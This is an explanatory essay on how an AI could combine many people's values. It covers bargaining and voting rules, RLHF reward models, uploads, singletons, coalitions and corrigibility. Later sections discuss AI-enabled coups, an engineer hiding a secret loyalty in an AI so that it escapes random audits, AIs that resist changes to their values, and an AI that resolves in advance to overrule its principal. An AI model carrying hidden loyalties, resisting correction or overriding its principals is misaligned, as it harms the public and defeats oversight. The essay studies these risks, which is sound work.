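The mathematician John Nash suggested a different rule for people who are bargaining. It picks the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d is a person's fallback, meaning what she would get if they failed to agree. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The result is Pareto-optimal, so no change could help one person without hurting the other. People in identical positions get the same. Changing somebody's scale makes no difference. And removing an option that the rule wouldn't have chosen makes no difference either.

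In the product above, both women get 0 without an agreement. Suppose the baker could instead rent a mill in the next town, which is worth 4 to her. She then gains 6 from the mill and only 1 from the garden, so the rule picks the mill. The rule also picks the mill if she can instead credibly threaten to make her neighbour worse off by 5 unless they agree, because the neighbour then gains 6 from the mill and 10 from the garden.

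| Situation | Sum (mill, garden) | Nash product (mill, garden) |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | **11**, 10 | 10, **25** |
| Neighbour's scores tripled | 13, **20** | 30, **75** |
| Baker would get 4 without agreement | **11**, 10 | **6**, 5 |
| Neighbour would get −5 without agreement | **11**, 10 | **60**, 50 |

Nash also allowed people to agree on a lottery, which makes these jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. In the first situation, the best lottery gives the mill a 12.5% chance. If the baker has a fallback of 4, the mill's chance rises to 52.5%, and her expected score rises from about 5.6 to 7.6, while her neighbour's falls from 4.5 to 2.9.

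The women want the same things in all four rows, but the decision changes with the scale somebody chose for their scores or with what each woman could do without the other. Through weights, scales and fallbacks, the result therefore depends on initial conditions, including who was rich or dangerous when the bargaining began. Großmann cites an argument by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik that aggregating preferences may only relocate the moral choices. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling want AI to follow principles that come from a fair process, and Großmann similarly replies that somebody must still define a fair process. He is right, but that may be an easier problem, because two people who disagree about the mill could agree that neither of them should choose the scales.

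### Counting votes

Voting avoids the problem of scales, because a ballot can record the order of a person's preferences without their strength. But voting has another problem, which can arise with only three voters and three options. Suppose the baker's sister also votes, and somebody suggests a playground as a third option.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Mill | Garden | Playground |
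| Neighbour | Garden | Playground | Mill |
| Sister | Playground | Mill | Garden |

Two of the three women prefer the mill to the garden, two prefer the garden to the playground, and two prefer the playground to the mill. Whatever the AI chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If it holds a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

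The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only rules for combining individual rankings into a group ranking that meet certain conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the same person's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists these conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and produce a complete, consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must also depend only on how individuals rank those two.

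Most researchers respond by giving up the last condition, but many rules are possible without it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then count again | A, B, C |
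| Ranked pairs | Where majorities form a cycle, ignore the narrowest one | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules, so whoever picks the rule picks the winner.

Another response is to choose by lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which set each option's chance so that no other option or lottery would beat the chosen lottery by majority vote on average. With the baker, her neighbour and her sister, each plan gets a one in three chance. With the 23 voters, B gets 7 chances in 11, A gets 3 and C gets 1. A lottery seems fair for a plot of land, but it would be uncomfortable to leave the future of a galaxy to chance.

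Voters may also lie, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences, as do many rules that use scores. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4, closer to what she wants, by claiming 0. She can't do this if the AI uses the median, which is 6 either way. Perfect value transfer would remove most of this problem, since the AI would know what everyone really wanted, but it wouldn't remove the cycle, because the three women were being honest.

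### A parliament of values

A more flexible idea is the moral parliament, which Bostrom described in 2009 while working with Toby Ord on how a single person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. An AI that served many people could instead give seats to each person or moral outlook. Conitzer and colleagues make a similar proposal, to treat ethical principles as the "voters" that judge an AI's answers.

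Under majority rule, a group with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should act as if each proposal's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the parliament would adopt the proposal with the most votes. If the baker and her neighbour have equal numbers of delegates, each side expects a coin toss between the mill and the garden, worth 7.5 to the baker and 3 to her neighbour. A smaller mill with a walled garden behind it, worth 8 to the baker and 4 to her neighbour, would be better for both, so both sides should vote for it. Maximising the sum or the Nash product would also select this plan, but only the parliament gives its members a reason to look for it.

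How the seats are divided matters as much as the weights did. If the baker has 90% of the delegates, she expects 9.5 from the vote, so she has no reason to accept 8. The delegates must also act as if something false were true, and nobody has fully worked out how they should bargain. A parliament may still suit problems that people can't yet describe well enough for a formula, since its delegates can suggest new options.

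### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. People rarely do, and their disagreement changes which rule they should want the AI to follow. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations deciding whether to share one powerful AI or build one each. He shows that if their beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can leave both worse off than another agreement would.

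*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a score of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the colour.

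The robot can't act this way with fixed weights, because it has to favour Alice in one case and Bob in the other. Critch and Russell prove that under a Pareto-optimal agreement, the AI must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the AI then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 90% and 10%. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it updates how much each person's wishes count.

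Over many observations, small differences in forecasting accuracy become large differences in influence. Suppose the baker assigns a 50% probability to each of 20 independent events, her rival assigns 60%, and all the events happen. If they started with equal weights, the rival would have 86% of the weight after 10 events and 97% after all 20. The baker could lose almost all her influence because she was worse at forecasting the price of wheat, even if her values were excellent.

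The bet seems suspicious because it produces a total score of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake would produce 40. For the bet to be at least as good as half the cake, the chance of red must be at least two thirds for Alice and at most one third for Bob. Both can prefer the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. The result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so an AI that could bring them to agree about the cake might serve them better than one that settled their bets. Critch and Russell also say that the loser must still be willing to honour the contract afterwards. They think sharing an AI would still be worth it if it stopped nations from racing to build separate ones.

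### What current training does

AI companies already aggregate people's values, though few of them describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward model that gives every answer a score r. They usually assume that the chance of a reviewer preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The method treats disagreement as noise around one correct score, but no such score exists if some reviewers want a blunt answer and others want a gentle one.

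Halpern and colleagues explain that if the model could give each answer any score and had unlimited data, it would rank the answers by Borda count. This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be part of why chatbots can sound bland.

It also makes the result depend on how many similar options there are. Suppose three of five townspeople prefer the mill to the garden, so the mill wins by 3 points to 2. Then somebody adds a second garden design that everyone likes slightly less than the first. The mill now gets 6 points, the first garden 7 and the second 2, so the first garden wins. This happens easily in training because language models can phrase the same answer in hundreds of ways. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others can prevent it, but then engineers must decide which answers count as similar.

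Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they calculate scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that the standard method can then rank B above A even when every reviewer prefers A, which no standard voting rule would do. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get the unanimous one wrong.

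Ge and colleagues designed a rule that also meets these conditions. It considers only the answers that some set of feature weights could rank first, and puts first the one that wins the most majority contests. It fills the remaining places in the same way and never overrules a unanimous preference. The researchers call their results theoretical and did not set out to beat existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a method that engineers can run on incomplete preferences. The method broke the conditions less often than the standard linear model, but it is not guaranteed to meet them.

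Simple comparisons also leave out how much people care. If the AI learned only that one woman prefers the mill and the other prefers the garden, it couldn't tell whether they had scored the options 10 and 1 or were nearly indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each person isn't enough to determine which option a rule that favors more equal outcomes, such as the Nash product, would pick, but two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

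Some companies have asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Their software sorted people into groups with similar opinions and scored each rule by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed. With two groups, a rule with 90% support in one and 20% in the other would score 18%, while a rule with 50% in both would score 25%. Because this method multiplies support instead of adding it, the garden would have beaten the mill. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested questions, compared the results with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. These trials are encouraging, but each company chose the participants and the method and could ignore any result it disliked.

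### Who gets counted?

Every rule needs a list of whose values count, and uploading makes this list easy to manipulate. If each emulation had a vote, someone in a town of 100 people could win every election by making 100 copies of herself. Copying would also work under the other rules. The neighbour needs one copy to make the sum favour the garden, by 15 to 12. The baker needs two to make the Nash product favour the mill, because three bakers and one neighbour give 10 × 10 × 10 × 1 = 1,000 for the mill and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 for the garden. Conitzer and colleagues mention a condition called false-name-proofness, under which nobody can gain by voting from several accounts. A society with emulations would need a similar condition so that nobody could gain by copying themselves.

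*3. Uploading* proposes counting the original biological person, so that she and all her copies would share one vote and one unit of moral worth. This removes the incentive to multiply, and most people would probably find it fair on the day of the copying. It looks less fair once a thousand copies have spent years in different jobs and want different things. An AI that followed the rule would also give each copy's pain only a thousandth of the weight it gave anyone else's, although each copy might suffer as much as she would. The AI could instead split the vote but count everyone's suffering in full. A person could then still draw resources towards her copies by making more of them. An engineer could also edit a copy gradually until nobody could say whether it was still the same voter.

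Ordinary elections also leave people out. A commenter on the essay pointed out that every country restricts voting by age, citizenship and so on. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals might need other people to represent them. A representative can report that a hen avoids pain, but has to guess what the hen would think of a plan for the next century. Nash's rule raises a further problem because it measures gains from each party's fallback. If a hen's fallback is a cage, a slightly bigger cage counts as a gain.

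Future people could outweigh everyone alive now. If a trillion people will live in the future and each counts equally, the 8 billion alive now have less than 1% of the weight. The number of future people also depends on what the AI does. An AI that maximises the sum of everyone's scores can raise it by creating more people whose lives score above zero, even if nobody alive today wants them. With the Nash product, including one person who gains nothing from any plan makes every plan score zero. Coherent extrapolated volition counts only people alive now, in the hope that they would care about everyone else. This is simpler but leaves future people and animals dependent on our kindness.

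### A universe each

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) assumes that engineers can learn each person's values, and he suggests skipping the step of combining them, which he considers the hardest one left. A superintelligent AI would instead give each person a simulated universe that adapts to what they want. People could live there as emulations, or stay biological while robots look after their bodies. The baker could have her mill and the neighbour her garden, for scores of 10 and 5, which is better than either plan for the shared plot.

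Each person could undo choices she regretted. If the AI running one universe failed, it would harm only that universe's inhabitants. People could visit one another or choose to live together. Those who shared a universe would have to compromise again, so Yampolskiy would give them a "divorce" option.

Yampolskiy claims that this arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want. That overlooks many ordinary values. The baker wants her actual children to do well, and she can't get that from a simulation of them. Her sister, who values only happiness that comes from something real, might consider her own universe almost worthless. He suggests making people forget that they are in a simulation, to keep them from feeling that nothing outside their own minds is real. The sister would then wrongly believe she had what she wanted.

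The other inhabitants of a private universe are a harder problem. Yampolskiy describes them as characters without consciousness, so someone who wants to be a tyrant can be one without hurting anybody. But a character good enough to keep the baker company for a thousand years might need a mind much like hers. If that character were conscious, its wishes would count too, and her universe would have the same aggregation problem as the town.

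Somebody must also look after the computers that run these universes, and Yampolskiy proposes an AI in the outside world. It would divide resources between the universes and stop people from sabotaging each other's. The baker may want a universe with a billion galaxies, while her neighbour may want a small garden that lasts a million times longer. The AI would need weights, scales or fallbacks to decide how much computing power each person gets.

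## Is it safer to concentrate intelligence or to spread it?

An AI that shared out computing power among everyone's private universes would have no rival, so it would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that a singleton also controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that people hardly notice from day to day. A world government wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within its reach.

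Suppose engineers can transfer values perfectly. They could let the baker's AI rule everybody, build a combined AI that rules by aggregating everyone's values, or give each person an AI and put none of the AIs in charge.

### What a singleton could stop

A singleton could settle the two bakers' dispute by closing both shops on Sundays. Bostrom argues that some much larger problems of this kind may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. Under a singleton, countries wouldn't need to arm themselves out of fear of one another, and nobody would burn up galaxies in a race to claim them.

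A singleton could also change which values help a group compete, for example by taxing ruthless groups so that kinder ones no longer fell behind, or by forbidding anyone to build Carlsmith's locusts. If people formed it by agreement, it could share out the benefits of a powerful technology instead of letting the first group to develop it keep them all.

These benefits come from having no rivals, whatever the singleton's values are. An AI with Stalin's values would end arms races too.

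### Technologies that help a few people destroy a great deal

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are helpful inventions, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. They could have tried to keep it secret, but others would have rediscovered it, and sooner or later somebody would have used it.

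He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly today's, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

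He describes four kinds of danger. The last column shows how AIs that served their owners perfectly could make each one worse.

| Example | Who does the damage | What faithful AIs could add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | A few people who want destruction | Each of them gets a clever helper |
| A war that only the first to attack survives | Powerful states | Each state's AI sees the advantage of attacking first |
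| Much worse global warming | Millions of people who each do a little harm | Each AI finds its owner the cheapest option |
| A physics experiment with a hidden danger | People who mean no harm | AIs run far more experiments |

Spreading power is hardest to defend if weapons of mass destruction are easy to make. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and that no threat of punishment would stop them. That is more than 8,000 people out of 8 billion. If everyone had an AI that was perfectly faithful to them, these people would have AIs that pursued their destructive goals.

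Denying AIs to people who seem dangerous would help less than you might expect. Suppose a new weapon could wreck civilisation if enough people used it, but we know so little about how many would be enough that 1 to 10 seems as likely as 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. If 1,000 people are willing to use the weapon, there is a 75% chance that this is enough. If screening stops half of them, the chance falls only to about 67%.

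Bostrom therefore thinks a general defence would need both strong global governance and extremely effective policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, an AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He estimates this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. A singleton could run such a system everywhere, but in a world of independent states the defence would fail if even one refused.

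A singleton might help less against the hidden danger, because it could make the same mistake as everyone else. But it would be under less pressure to hurry. Suppose the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would finish first, whereas a singleton could have waited.

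The weight this argument deserves depends on whether there is a black ball in the urn. Bostrom considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns of the costs of relying too much on governance. The physicist Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't end humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, at great expense, and he thinks bioengineering now puts world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

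Nielsen also thinks making AI obedient won't solve this. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure diseases also understands it well enough to cause them, and AI that speeds up science will find dangerous things sooner as well as useful ones. He isn't sure whether uploading people would make the problem better or worse.

### Would a singleton stay united?

Governing a planet involves billions of tasks at once, so a singleton would probably work through many copies or parts. If their values drifted apart, the world would gradually return to competition among rivals.

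Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests a way to prevent this. Engineers could save one emulation, test its loyalties in staged situations, and then run as many copies as they needed. They would delete each copy after a short period of work, before its experiences could change its values, and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves in this way for the aims they share. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with such copies, with perhaps one official for every other resident. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

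The baker would be a poor choice for this, because each copy of her would want to go on living and see her children. But some people might not mind being deleted. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with a similar view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Competition would favour such people, since an employer could save a copy of one of them at their most alert, run it for an hour, then delete it and start again from the saved version.

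Superorganisms might also be more dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a disaster, but a superorganism might see it as routine, since it could replace the lost copies as soon as it had new computers.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would hold such a group together on a large scale. Families and small teams often share values closely, but nations much less so. Even identical goals don't guarantee good coordination, and people with different goals can coordinate fairly well through property, contracts and trade.

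Resetting the copies has a drawback too, because it erases what they have learned. Suppose one copy of the baker has learned to run a port and another a hospital. If engineers return both to the original saved state, neither can do its new job. If they save each copy after its training, the copies keep their skills but now have different outlooks, and there may be no known way to merge them back into one. With thousands of jobs, there would be thousands of slightly different bakers. Hanson concludes that organisations of emulations might grow somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect one to cover the world.

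His argument is mainly relevant to whether such a group would win a competition. A singleton that had already won could survive a lot of waste. But competition could continue inside it. If the departments that exaggerate their needs get bigger budgets, exaggeration will spread, even if every department started with the same values. Suppressing all rivalry might prevent this but leave the singleton stagnant and fragile.

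Distance would make supervision harder still. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for a reply to a question it sent home. Human government has become more centralised over time, and Bostrom takes this as evidence that a singleton is more likely than not. But this happened while everyone lived on one planet, and a singleton that stayed united on Earth might still break up as it spread through the galaxy.

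### Nobody outside to correct it

A singleton that stayed united would make its mistakes everywhere. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, it may fall behind its neighbours, some of its people may leave, and others may see that life is better across the border and demand reform. Bostrom points out that none of this would restrain a bad singleton. He suggests that a good one might keep a variety of societies inside it, but it could shut them down if it went bad.

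Suppose, for illustration, that a good singleton has a 0.1% chance of turning bad each year and never recovers if it does. It has only a 37% chance of still being good after 1,000 years. Now suppose that a good country in a divided world is ten times as likely to turn bad, at 1% a year, but that a bad country has a 10% chance of recovering each year thanks to its neighbours. In the long run, about 9% of countries will be bad at any time.

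But a divided world can also fail permanently. If it has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, it too has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. So the choice depends largely on whether permanent tyranny or permanent destruction is more likely, and nobody can estimate either risk well. Bostrom accepts that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, he says, political progress might end because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He gives a reason for surveillance and global governance but declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

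The combined AI is less vulnerable than the baker's AI to one person's faults, but it is still vulnerable to a bad rule. If its designers decided that a copy's pain counts for a thousandth of anyone else's, the AI would apply that rule to every copy in existence.

### How somebody could seize control

Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than humans could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to try.

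According to *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators currently need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, so enough refusals can bring a ruler down. An AI workforce could do these jobs while remaining loyal to one leader. Successful value transfer makes this problem worse, because if every soldier were an AI with the president's values, none would refuse an order the president believed in.

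A dishonest engineer could also build a secret loyalty to himself into a combined AI that seems to serve everyone. He could give his own values enormous weight, but only in decisions about who controls the AI. If one decision in a million is about control, an inspector who checks 1,000 decisions at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing one. She would do better to look for those decisions deliberately or, if the engineers allow it, to inspect how they built the system.

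The other route does not require a disloyal AI. A few officials or executives might have sole access to AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and could use it to gain more power until they were able to seize the rest. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three forms this could take. Plotters might turn an existing army against the government, a private group might build its own armed forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

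Davidson and colleagues distinguish between power being concentrated in a few AI projects and power being concentrated in a few people within a project. The distinction matters because ten competing companies offer little protection if one is far ahead and a single executive controls it. They want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

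Most of these safeguards require someone independent of the AI's controller. They could protect a combined AI while people were building it, but once it ruled everything, any auditor would work only with its permission, and there would be no other supplier.

### A world of many emulations

Wyeth would rather live among competing emulations, which he thinks sounds more interesting than "letting Sam Altman build us a benevolent machine god". In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he says that if he were among the first people uploaded, he would try to upload many others next rather than make himself a singleton. Dai asked why the first uploads would necessarily share power once they had it. Wyeth could answer only for himself, so his plan may still depend on the character of the first few people uploaded.

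MacAskill also favours spreading power. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that any single ruler would probably be wrong about morality, even after reflection. He also said that rulers are worse than a random sample of people, because gaining supreme power tends to require ruthlessness, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. And he thinks rulers are less likely to improve their values, because people usually rethink their values in arguments with equals, and a ruler has no equals. The combined AI avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to fight their way to the top for their values to count.

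Equals can also restrain one another, as Wyeth expects emulations to do, and most may never want to attack. MacAskill argues that people in rich democracies rarely rebel because they have comfortable lives to lose, and he proposes giving AIs a similar attitude to risk. If an AI valued every dollar equally and had a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, you would have to offer it $500 trillion not to try. Most people would settle for far less in return for a safe life, and a faithful copy of them should too.

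Restraint is harder when power can shift quickly. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. If one of 100 equally powerful emulations doubled its copies every day while the others hesitated, it would outnumber them within a week, provided it could get enough computers. Even if power were spread among many emulations, most of them could live in a few giant cities, as Hanson expects, and a few large bombs could then kill nearly all of them.

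One commenter on Wyeth's post was more worried about what people would do in private. Somebody with a server full of emulations could do anything to them without anyone finding out, and some people enjoy having power over others. A government could inspect the servers, but the commenter doubted it would keep doing so. They thought modern democracies are stable largely because the public could overthrow the government if it had to. Emulations on private servers couldn't overthrow anyone, so over time the law would shift to suit their owners.

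Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an emulation society in that much detail, and that people would put massive effort into planning for it if uploading looked practical. The commenter wanted a plan now, because large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and uploading could create larger ones than ever. Wyeth later added that surveillance might be easier in an emulation society, but that suffering could be on a much larger scale.

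Concentrating power might not reduce this kind of abuse. Suppose 1% of people would torture emulations if nobody could stop them. If each of 8 billion people had a private server, 80 million servers would be torture chambers. If one randomly chosen person controlled all the servers, there would be a 99% chance of no torture chambers and a 1% chance of 8 billion. The expected number of torture chambers is 80 million either way, and it would be higher under a single ruler if cruel people are more likely to become rulers. The combined AI would probably do best, because it could ban torture on behalf of the 99%, and on behalf of the emulations too if its rules counted them.

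### Defence without a ruler

People who want to keep power spread out still need a way to deal with dangerous technology, and one option is to make the world harder to damage. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, where people protect houses with safer materials, alarms and building codes rather than by making matches that can't burn houses down. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. For engineered diseases, he mentions securing buildings and an early idea for wearable devices that would detect threats and help the body respond.

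Bostrom similarly wants inventors to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. But he doesn't think this is enough, because attack may stay easier than defence for some weapons, however good technology becomes.

Watching for danger helps too, but it gives the watcher power over everyone else. Nielsen therefore wants methods that limit the watcher by design, because relying on a trusted authority is "a single point of failure". With cryptography, for example, a company that makes DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences while the order stays encrypted, and a weapons inspector might confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. Nobody yet knows how to protect a whole society this way, but finding out how would make a world of many AIs much safer.

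### Between one AI and many

Many AIs could also serve their owners within shared limits. Companies already train assistants to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. MacAskill would go a little further and give AIs some broadly acceptable concern for other people, without having them promote a particular moral view. Such an AI would refuse to help its owner commit mass murder. Because a perfectly faithful AI would help, there is good reason not to want one for everybody.

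But the limits have to last. Nielsen cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a freely available language model for a few hundred dollars, making it much more helpful to someone seeking a dangerous virus. If anyone can retrain an AI, shared limits will mainly restrict people who wouldn't have misused it.

A shared code might partly enforce itself if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Suppose the baker's AI loses 2 points a year by following the code, but gains 5 points multiplied by the share of the population that also follows it, because those followers offer it good terms. The AI then benefits from joining once more than 40% of others have joined. Bostrom says that if everyone adopted such a code and it coordinated society well enough, the result would be a singleton, although nobody would be in charge. The code would still do little to stop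 someone who wanted destruction more than good terms of trade.

A more familiar compromise is for several countries, mainly democracies, to build superintelligent AI together, an approach Forethought has explored. MacAskill told Wiblin that he was looking for the best version of such a project, not claiming it was the ideal path. He thinks the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone, which worries him more. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but he thinks the members of a coalition are unlikely to all do so, even if there are only five. The members would also write the AI's basic rules together, and each would want to ensure the AI wouldn't help another member's leader seize power at home.

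How much safety this adds depends on who can act alone. Suppose each of five countries independently has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and any that does will try to misuse the AI.

| Who could misuse the AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| The country with the computers, alone | 20% |
| Any one of the five, alone | 67% |
| Any three acting together | 6% |
| Only all five together | 0.03% |

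A coalition whose computers are all in one country could therefore be no safer than a national project. Requiring all five members to agree almost rules out joint misuse, but it also lets any member block a useful decision, and there is a 67% chance that at least one member has become authoritarian. The risks may not be independent. If there is a 5% chance that something turns all five authoritarian, such as AI that is very good at political persuasion, then the overall chance that all five are authoritarian can't be below 5%.

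Members would also need to check on one another. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with an emulation loyal to each member. Each team would work inside a sealed program that every member could examine, and any inspector could raise the alarm by sending a short public message. Engineers would then return the inspectors to their saved states so they couldn't carry military secrets home. Shulman suggests that methods like this could eventually join many rival groups into a singleton.

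Wiblin told MacAskill that some people had found the proposal dystopian because the coalition might have to get rid of its competitors to stay safe. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and called this his main worry about the project. Countries outside the coalition might try to stop it by force before it succeeded. Bostrom similarly says that creating a singleton can be dangerous when others have enough power to resist.

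If people could trust its rules and its builders, the combined AI would be better than the baker's AI in almost every way. It could stop the same races and weapons without depending on one person's character. The choice between the combined AI and many AIs is much closer. The combined AI would be the better choice if weapons of mass destruction were easy to make, but a serious chance that somebody could capture it would be a reason to prefer many AIs with shared limits.

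| Arrangement | What it helps to prevent | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One AI serving one person or group | Arms races, selection for ruthless values, easy weapons in private hands | One person's faults imposed on everyone, with no way out |
| One AI combining many people's values | The same dangers, and rule by one person's values | A bad rule applied everywhere, secret loyalties, capture by its builders |
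| Many AIs, each faithful to its owner | A single mistake or takeover that affects everybody | Races, mass destruction by a few people, hidden abuse on private servers |
| Many AIs with shared limits | Some misuse, without a central ruler | Owners who remove the limits, and disputes over who sets them |
| A coalition of democracies | A takeover by one leader, if no member can act alone | Deadlock, capture by the host country, conflict with countries left out |

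## Can later correction make up for a poor start?

If people could fix an AI's mistakes later, it would matter less whose values it holds or which rule it uses to combine them. The baker doesn't need a perfect manager if she can ring him from abroad, tell him he has misjudged something and rely on him to change. An AI that accepts such correction is called corrigible. At a minimum, a corrigible AI lets people switch it off or alter its goals. In the broader sense of the word, it also keeps them informed, helps them find its faults and makes sure that any AI it builds is corrigible too.

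The motive that may protect an AI's values from drift also makes the AI resist correction. The baker wouldn't take a pill that made her stop caring about her children, and an AI with her values wouldn't accept a similar change to them. A perfect transfer therefore makes the AI only as willing to be corrected as she is, and some people are barely willing.

### Before the copy is finished

Wyeth treats corrigibility mainly as protection while the transfer is unfinished. Without a brain scanner, a program would have to learn about the baker gradually and act on its best guess at her interests. Halfway through, that guess might be badly wrong about something important, such as how much she minds dying, and the program might kill her before it learned why it shouldn't. So in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he says the program should know that it is "a work in progress" and want somebody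 to complete it. Better scanning shortens this dangerous stage, and Wyeth suggests, with a question mark, that an instant scan would make corrigibility completely unnecessary.

The question mark is justified because a finished copy still has the baker's faults. Wyeth also expects the copy to drift, so it would need correcting later even by her standards.

His plan also depends on having more than one attempt. He would train the imitation from scratch instead of adapting a huge existing model, so that a failed copy probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the person. He thinks engineers should get several tries as long as the copy's abilities don't get far ahead of its alignment. That is a good reason to worry less about the first attempt, but only until a copy is powerful enough to prevent another attempt.

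### The basin of attraction

Some researchers hope that an AI's alignment doesn't have to be exact at the start. A roughly aligned AI would help to improve its own alignment, and its errors would shrink over time. The starting points from which this would happen form a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it is dropped.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai quotes Christiano's argument for such a basin. An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. So an AI that has inherited a distorted version of the baker's values will tend to pass the distortion on, perhaps with new errors. But a corrigible AI prefers to build agents that share the baker's preferences, including those it hasn't yet understood. It might wrongly believe that she would sack her oldest employee to save money, yet still know that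 she would want it to check first.

Later correction can make up for a poor start only if the AI's errors leave it willing to be corrected. Imagine an AI that is fond of a baker and her sister. It resolves to help the baker with everything unless she tries to hurt her sister. The baker would never do that, but the AI may wrongly conclude that she is trying to, and it has already decided to overrule her in that case.

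People also have to be able to see the errors. If every example the AI learned from contains the same mistake, neither the AI nor the people who wrote the examples will be much help in finding it.

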